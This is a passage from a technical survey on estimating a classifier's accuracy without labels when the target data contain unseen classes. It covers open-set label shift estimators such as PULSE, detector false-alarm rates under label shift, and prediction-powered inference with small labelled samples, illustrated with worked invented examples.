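| Not reliably | 9 |

Suppose an estimator used this score and threshold, and 20% of the target data came from one unseen type. That type would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the estimated accuracy if it were one of the first ten, but 10 points if the classifier accepted it half the time. An average over the 22 types would not describe either case. The result shows how much unseen classes can differ, but not how large ATC's error would be, because the score is not softmax confidence.

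The accepted traffic was also spread unevenly over the known devices. Precision, the share of a label's predictions that are right, fell by 0.2 to 0.5 for four device types and by as much as 0.90 for one brand of camera. A fall of 0.90 means that precision was at least 0.90 before the new devices arrived and at most 0.10 afterwards. Recall, the share of a known device's traffic that is labelled correctly, stayed stable, so accuracy measured only on known devices would have changed little.

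Unseen classes are harder to handle when they resemble known ones. The Semantic Shift Benchmark focuses on unseen classes that share many visual attributes with the known classes, while keeping the style of the images largely the same. Bahavan and colleagues changed how a network learns to group its training images and report gains of up to 4.7% on this benchmark in AUROC, OSCR and known-class accuracy. They also cite an earlier finding that ordinary classifiers can match specialised open-set methods if their known-class accuracy is high enough.

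A higher source accuracy also loosens ATC's threshold, so that finding does not imply that ATC works better for more accurate classifiers. Suppose a better network lowers FPR95 from 60% to 45% while raising source accuracy from 85% to 95%. With the invented detector above, $H_U$ would rise from 35% to 45%, even though the new network detects unseen classes better.

Du's dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), explains that standard training minimises errors on familiar data without accounting for anything else, which leads to overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data. This is a reason to expect high confidence on at least some unseen classes, and it supports the direction of the bias derived in the previous section. The size of the bias still depends on the classifier and the unseen class.

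A user with no labels would also need to know how well a detector works on the target. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) estimates this with Gscore, which needs no labels marking which examples are unfamiliar. Gscore correlated strongly with actual detector performance on a benchmark of 200 real-world datasets. It does not estimate the classifier's accuracy, and the correlation does not show how far off an individual estimate of detector performance would be.

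### Label shift changes the false-alarm rate

A detector set to accept 95% of known images should raise false alarms on the other 5%. Guarrera and colleagues found that this false-alarm rate changes with the class proportions, because a single threshold rejects some classes more often than others. Suppose a detector flags 3% of moles and 13% of melanomas as unknown. If the source data are 80% moles and 20% melanomas, the overall rate is 5%. At a clinic with equal numbers of both, it is 8%, even though there are no new classes.

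Guarrera and colleagues simulated such changes for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using its largest logit as the score. The false-alarm rate varied more widely around 5% as the proportions changed more, typically deviating by about one percentage point. They warn that even a small rise can matter, because known examples usually make up most of the data. If ten of 1,000 target images come from unseen classes, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms and a 6% rate about 59.

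This is also why no single threshold suits every target. If the target had 200 unseen images instead of ten, the same 5% rate would produce only 40 false alarms, far fewer per unseen image. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) points out that a rejection threshold is hard to set because the share of unseen examples is generally unknown.

As a remedy, Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, set to accept 95% of the known images that receive that label. In their simulations, the overall acceptance rate then stayed almost constant. It can still vary, because a change in class proportions also changes the mix of true classes among the images that receive each label.

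ATC's label-shift bias has the same cause. The share of known-class images above its threshold, $H_K$, changes with the class proportions, while $H_U$ changes only if the mix of unseen classes does. A target with both kinds of change can therefore have two errors that add up or partly cancel, and neither a detector's published false-alarm rate nor its FPR95 would show which.

### Vision-language models with a fixed list

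A vision-language model such as CLIP, which FRAP uses, may have been trained on far more classes than are on the list of names it chooses from. "Unseen" here therefore means only that the correct name is not on that list.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tests models on each image twice, first with all of the dataset's class names and then without the names of anything in the image. Every prediction in the second run is therefore wrong. This isolates errors on unlisted classes, which is particularly useful for object detection. In an ordinary detection test, a false detection can also come from a badly placed box, a duplicate or a confusion between two listed classes.

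For classification, counting the errors in the second run is uninformative unless the model can abstain, because there is nothing but errors. The confidences are more useful. If the model turns its similarity scores into probabilities with a softmax, removing a name rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. For an image that the model first classified correctly with probability $p_1$, and whose runner-up had probability $p_2$, the new confidence is

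$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_1}$$

The next table applies this formula to three invented images, each with an original confidence of 0.90.

| Runner-up's probability | All other classes together | Confidence without the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When the correct class is removed from the list, the model can be as confident in a wrong answer as it was in the right one if one remaining class is by far the closest alternative, but its confidence drops sharply if the remaining classes are about equally unlikely. High confidence on the full list doesn't predict which will happen.

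The two runs would supply most of what a direct test of AC needs. The first gives accuracy and mean confidence with the correct names available, and the second gives mean confidence without them. A researcher could mix the two sets of results in any proportion and compare AC with the true accuracy at each share of images from unseen classes. The test removes different names for different images, whereas in real use one list of names covers the whole target. Removing a name from that list would also raise the model's confidence on some images of the remaining classes.

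Leaving a class name off a vision-language model's list reproduces a mistake that a user could make. A fair test of an ordinary classifier requires retraining it without the class. Deleting the melanoma logit from a trained skin-lesion classifier leaves features that still reflect training on melanomas. A classifier trained without melanomas might represent them differently and give them different confidences.

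## Can the share of unseen classes be estimated and the accuracy corrected?

A user who knows the unseen share π can correct an estimate of known-class accuracy by multiplying it by 1 − π. In the worked case, where known-class accuracy is 85% and π is 20%, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 85% = 68%. Estimating π without labels is harder. Counting low-confidence images is not enough, because a classifier can also be uncertain about known classes. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) attributes this uncertainty to inherently ambiguous inputs and to classes with few training examples. The methods below compare the distribution of target inputs with the source's, and each needs an assumption about the new class.

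### Open-set label shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, extended label shift to targets with a new class. (All three also worked on ATC.) Only the proportions of the known classes may change, as in ordinary label shift, but the target may also contain one class that the source lacks. Several unseen classes count as one. Clinics C and D both fit this description if their images of the known classes look like the source's. If $q'_j$ is the share of known class $j$ in the target, the target inputs follow

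$$p_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q'_j\,p_s(x\mid j) + \pi\,p_{\text{new}}(x), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} q'_j = 1-\pi$$

Labelled source data give $p_s(x\mid j)$ and unlabelled target data give $p_t(x)$, but no data give $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ directly. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that π therefore cannot be determined from these data. For example, images from a target with 80% known classes and 20% carcinomas also fit a target with 60% known classes and a 40% "new class", half of which looks exactly like the known classes.

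A common workaround is to attribute as much of the target as possible to the known classes, which gives the smallest π that fits the data. The true share may be higher. If a quarter of the carcinomas had the same distribution as known-class images, this approach would give a π of 15% and an accuracy of about 72%, 4 points too high.

### Conditions that determine the unseen share

Garg and colleagues proved that, if every class occurs in the target, a condition they call weak positivity is necessary. Weak positivity means that some set of inputs never occurs in the new class, and that the known classes' distributions are linearly independent on that set.

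Weak positivity is not enough, as an invented example shows. A classifier separates moles from melanomas, and every image is one of four types. In the source, types 1 to 4 make up 50, 30, 10 and 10% of moles, and 10, 10, 30 and 50% of melanomas. The classifier labels types 1 and 2 as moles and types 3 and 4 as melanomas, so it is right on 80% of each class. The table shows two explanations of the same 1,000 target images.

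| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles, explanation A | 300 | 180 | 60 | 60 | 480 |
| Melanomas, explanation A | 32 | 32 | 96 | 160 | 256 |
| New class, explanation A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Moles, explanation B | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Melanomas, explanation B | 52 | 52 | 156 | 260 | 416 |
| New class, explanation B | 180 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
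| Images in total, either explanation | 332 | 212 | 176 | 280 | |

Both explanations satisfy weak positivity, because the new class never produces types 1 and 2 in A, or types 3 and 4 in B. But the unseen share is 8% and accuracy is 73.6% in A, while the unseen share is 28% and accuracy is 57.6% in B.

Garg and colleagues give two stronger conditions, either of which determines π:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some inputs that no other class produces, whether known or new. A pattern that occurs only in moles would be an example.
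- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

Labelled source data can show whether a pattern occurs only in moles among the known classes. They cannot show whether carcinomas also have it.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

If the source has only one class, open-set label shift becomes positive-unlabelled learning. The user has labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and everything else. The user can estimate the share of positives from the inputs that a classifier scores highest. Suppose the classifier gives a mole probability above 0.99 to 40% of source moles and 24% of target images. If only moles score that high, moles make up 24/40 = 60% of the target.

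With several known classes, a user could repeat this for each class and take what remains as π. But any image of another class above the cut-off inflates the estimate for that class. These errors add up across classes, so the remainder tends to be too small. Garg and colleagues designed PULSE to reduce this problem:

1. Train a classifier on the source, and estimate each known class's share of the target from the highest scores, as above.
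2. Keep only the ratios between these shares.
3. Resample the source to match the ratios. The known classes together now act as a single positive class.
4. Train a second network to distinguish the resampled source from the target, and estimate π from this network's highest scores.
5. Continue training the second network, but ignore the target examples that look most like the source. The fraction to ignore is the current estimate of 1 − π. Update π and repeat.

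The next table gives the mean error in the estimated unseen share, in percentage points. "One class at a time" is the simpler procedure that PULSE replaces. "Source against target" trains a network to tell the two datasets apart without first adjusting the class proportions.

| Dataset | PULSE | One class at a time | Source against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 29.8 | 4.6 |
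| Entity-30 (photographs) | 5.4 | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| Newsgroups-20 (text) | 6.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
| Tabula Muris (cell biology) | 5.8 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| DermNet (skin disease) | 4.3 | 31.3 | 8.3 |

PULSE's error averages about 5 points. Garg and colleagues state that PULSE beats the alternatives on every dataset, but on CIFAR-100 the plain source-against-target network has a smaller error. They also tested five open-set adaptation methods, using the share of examples each method rejected as its estimate of π. These estimates were off by 12 to 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13 to 41 on CIFAR-100. Garg and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the fixed confidence thresholds that such methods often use.

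The true unseen shares in these tests ranged from 22% to 64%. A 5-point error would matter more at a clinic where only 5% of images belong to unseen classes, since the estimate might be zero. Garg and colleagues also created the shifts by splitting existing datasets, so the known classes looked the same in source and target. PULSE can fail if many of the images that score highest for a class belong to other classes.

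### Other assumptions about the new class

*An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) makes a stricter assumption, the class shift condition. The target is a mixture of the complete source distribution and a new class, so the known classes keep their relative proportions. Clinic C nearly meets this condition, but Clinic D does not because it has no dermatofibroma. A generalised version of the condition lets the proportions change and is essentially open-set label shift.

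Given π, Zhang and colleagues can estimate a classifier's error on the target without target labels, even if the classifier may answer "new class". For plain accuracy, their argument gives

$$\text{Acc}_T = (1-\pi)\,P_s(\text{correct}) + \big[P_t(\text{“new”}) - (1-\pi)\,P_s(\text{“new”})\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the share of target examples that belong to the new class and receive the answer "new". In the previous section's open-set example, the system rejected 24% of the target images and 15% of the known-class images, and it accepted and correctly named 82.5% of the known-class images. With π at 20%, the formula gives 0.8 × 82.5 + (24 − 0.8 × 15) = 78%, which matches the count in that section. An ordinary classifier never answers "new", so the bracketed expression is zero and the accuracy is (1 − π) times the known-class accuracy.

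This is the closest published method to an accuracy estimator for targets with unseen classes. Zhang and colleagues used the estimated error to train classifiers and choose their settings, then measured performance on separate labelled data. They estimated π with a kernel method, which compares samples through a similarity function. On handwritten digits, the estimates were close to the truth for known-class shares from 10% to 90%. Estimating each known class's share separately and adding the results worked at least as well as estimating the total share directly. This may not hold for larger problems, because the one-class-at-a-time procedure did badly on CIFAR-100.

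Liu and colleagues allow the new class to overlap with the known ones but restrict the shape of its distribution:

$$p(x\mid j) = p(x\mid 0)\,e^{\alpha_j + \beta_j^\top \phi(x)}$$

Here class 0 is any known class chosen as a reference, and $\phi(x)$ is a list of features the user picks in advance. The formula has to hold for every other class, including the new one. This rules out moving known-class images into the new class, because the resulting mixture would generally not have the required form. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each target example's class probabilities and refitting a logistic regression. It also produces confidence intervals for the shares.

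In a simulation with three known classes and an unseen share of 40%, the root-mean-square error in that share was 4.0 points for this method and 10.1 to 10.5 for PULSE. The 95% intervals contained the true share in 94.4% to 95.1% of runs. But Liu and colleagues generated the data so that their formula held exactly, and the classes overlapped more than PULSE's conditions allow. The simulation also had only six features, and Liu and colleagues leave high-dimensional features to future work. For images, they suggest using the internal features of a pretrained network as $\phi(x)$, but a user would have to assume that the formula holds for those features.

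Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, add a detector that separates familiar inputs from outliers. Their method has three stages: estimate an outlier share for the source, fit the target's class proportions by expectation-maximisation, and correct the target's outlier share for the detector's mistakes. The correction needs examples of outliers, which they make by blending source images with random noise. If the detector accepts a share $h_S$ of source images, $h_O$ of the reference outliers and $h_T$ of the target, then

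$$\pi = \frac{h_S - h_T}{h_S - h_O}$$

This method is adjusted classify and count, using the reference outliers to fill in the missing row of the confusion matrix. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of source images and 10% of reference outliers. If it accepts 78% of target images, the estimated unseen share is (95 − 78)/(95 − 10) = 20%.

The formula is right if the detector accepts real unseen classes at the same rate as the reference outliers. Carcinomas resemble known skin lesions much more than noisy images do. If the detector accepted 60% of carcinomas, it would accept 88% of a target with 20% carcinomas. The formula would then give a π of 8%, and the corrected accuracy would be 78% instead of 68%.

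The correction also requires the detector to accept every known class equally often, unless the known classes keep their proportions. The earlier detector does not meet this requirement, because it flagged 3% of moles and 13% of melanomas. At a clinic with equal numbers of moles and melanomas and no new class, it accepts 92% of images, so the formula wrongly gives an unseen share of 3.5%.

### From estimated shares to accuracy

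Under open-set label shift, the classifier's accuracy $a_j$ on each known class is the same in source and target. The estimated shares therefore give an accuracy estimate directly:

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_T = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat q'_j\,a_j = (1-\hat\pi)\times\text{reweighted known-class accuracy}$$

In the earlier binary example with a 20% unseen share, the classifier is right on 90% of positives and 80% of negatives. Using the correct class shares gives the true accuracy of 68%, whereas LEAP gave 86%.

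An error in π changes the accuracy estimate more than an equal error in the mix of known classes. If known-class accuracy is 85%, a 5-point error in π changes the estimate by 4.25 points. Mistaking 5% of the target for positives when they are negatives changes it by only 0.5 points in this example, because accuracy differs by 10 points between the two classes.

The mix can still matter. Liu and colleagues tested their method on data on mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the new class. The table shows the estimated shares in percent. The last row shows the result of the correction for invented class accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%.

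| | Truth | Liu and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price range | 20.0 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Second range | 20.0 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| Third range | 20.0 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| Highest range (new class) | 40.0 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| Corrected accuracy | 46.0 | 45.1 | 42.8 |

PULSE estimates the unseen share slightly more accurately, but assigns too much of the target to the third range, where accuracy is lowest. Its accuracy estimate is therefore 3.2 points too low, compared with 0.9 for the other method. Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 38.7% to 44.2% for the unseen share. For a classifier that is 85% accurate on known classes, this would mean an overall accuracy between 47% and 52%.

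No published study appears to have tested the complete correction by combining an estimated π with reweighted source accuracies and comparing the result with a fixed classifier's true accuracy. Garg and colleagues' results allow a partial calculation for a classifier trained only on the source. The last column below uses PULSE's mean error in π and assumes the user knows the exact accuracy on known classes.

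| Dataset | Known-class accuracy | Overall accuracy | Error if π is ignored (points) | Mean error after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 67.1% | 19.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 19.8 | 5.2 |

The correction looks worthwhile in both cases, but a full test would also have to include errors from the class accuracies and their weights, and shifts in which the assumptions fail.

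### When known classes also look different

All these methods need the known classes to look the same in source and target. If a new camera or a different group of patients changes how those classes look, the corrected estimate can be too low or too high.

Suppose 20% of the target images are carcinomas, and another 10% show known classes but were taken with a new camera. The new-camera images look unlike anything in the source, so an estimator such as PULSE could count them as new classes and put π at 30%. With a source accuracy of 85%, the corrected estimate is 0.7 × 85% = 59.5%, which counts every new-camera image as an error. If the classifier still gets 85% of those images right, its true accuracy is 0.8 × 85% = 68%, and the estimate is 8.5 points too low.

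Suppose the target has 60% moles, 20% melanomas and 20% carcinomas, and the classifier is right on 85% of each known class in the source. Blur makes half of the melanomas look exactly like the source's moles. An estimator then finds 70% moles, 10% melanomas and the correct unseen share π of 20%, so it still puts accuracy at 68%. But the classifier labels most of the blurred melanomas as moles. If it was trained only on moles and melanomas, it is right on 15% of the blurred melanomas, and true accuracy is 61%.

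Garg and colleagues leave such changes in appearance to future work. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) proposes CoLOR for cases where the known classes shift too. CoLOR trains a detector for each of several possible sizes of the new class. It discards detectors that flag too many source images and, of the rest, keeps the one that flags the most target images. Because the limit on false alarms applies to source images, using the flagged share of target images as π still requires assuming that the detector rarely flags known classes whose appearance has changed.

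### Labelling a random sample of the target

A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. The user draws target images at random, has experts label them, and counts how often the classifier is right. For $L$ labels and a true accuracy $A$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{L}}$$

With 200 labels and an accuracy of 68%, this is 6.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

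Annotators need a "none of these" option, and each such answer counts as an error by the classifier. Suppose they had to choose from the seven known classes and called every carcinoma a melanoma. If carcinomas made up 20% of the target and the classifier also called half of them melanomas, measured accuracy would be 10 points too high.

The same labels provide an estimate of π. If 40 of the 200 images are labeled "none of these", the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A rare new class may not appear in the sample. If π is 1%, the class will be absent from a random sample of 200 images 13% of the time, but it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1 point.

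Labeling a small random sample of target examples can estimate accuracy about as well as correcting for the estimated share of unseen classes, π. If known-class accuracy is exactly 85%, a mean error of 5 points in π gives a mean error of 4.25 points in accuracy. At a true accuracy of 68%, labeling about 75 randomly chosen target examples gives the same mean error, regardless of how the target differs from the source.

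### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few labels with predictions for many unlabelled examples. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right on labelled example $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be its confidence. With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled target examples, the general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes

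$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_T = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} c_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (z_i - \lambda c_i)$$

The user chooses λ. At λ = 0, the formula gives the accuracy on the labelled sample. At λ = 1, it subtracts the overconfidence measured on the labelled images from the average confidence on the unlabelled ones. For example, if average confidence is 80% on the unlabelled images and 78% on the labelled ones, and the classifier is right on 66.5% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 80 − (78 − 66.5) = 68.5%. DoC uses the same formula but measures overconfidence on the source instead of the target.

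Both groups of images are random draws from the same target, so their confidences have the same expected value. The two terms with λ therefore cancel on average, leaving the true accuracy. This holds for any fixed λ, however wrong the confidences are. Unseen classes do not affect the argument, because $z_i$ is 0 whenever an annotator answers "none of these". The argument fails if the labelled images are not a random sample, for instance if a clinic labels only its difficult cases.

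*No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that prediction-powered inference is unbiased for any set of predictions, but may not reduce the variance if they correlate only weakly with the truth. When the unlabelled target set is very large, the best choice of λ multiplies the margin of error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between confidence and correctness.

The next table applies this to two invented versions of the worked case. In both, the classifier is calibrated on known classes, with confidence 0.95 on three quarters of those images and 0.55 on the rest. Images from unseen classes make up 20% of the target, and the user has 200 labels.

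| | Unseen images: mean confidence 0.60 | Unseen images: all at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| AC's error | 12 points too high | 19 points too high |
| Margin with labels only (λ = 0) | 6.46 points | 6.46 points |
| Margin with λ = 1 | 5.17 points | 6.54 points |
| Margin with the best λ | 4.95 points | 6.40 points |
| Labels needed for the best margin without confidences | 340 | 204 |

If images from unseen classes usually get low confidence, using the confidences helps as much as 140 extra labels. If the classifier is very confident on all of those images, using the confidences helps only as much as four extra labels, and setting λ = 1 is slightly worse than ignoring the confidences.

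*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning the number of labels in advance. They reduce to the usual sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

Recalibrating the confidences on the same labels used to estimate accuracy is risky. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which the predictor was fitted to the same 200 labels used for estimation, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, which fits the predictor on one part of the labels and applies it to another, raised this to 94.0%.

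Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, estimate performance more accurately from very few labels by making stronger assumptions about the data. Their method, SSME, fits a mixture model with one component per class to the scores of several classifiers on 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, then uses the model to infer the missing labels. Across several performance measures, SSME reduced estimation error 5.1-fold compared with using the labels alone.

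SSME's mixture covers a fixed list of classes, so an unseen class has no component. A user could add a "none of these" component, but Shanmugam and colleagues did not test this. If 20% of examples belong to unseen classes, a set of 20 labelled examples would include only about four for fitting that component.
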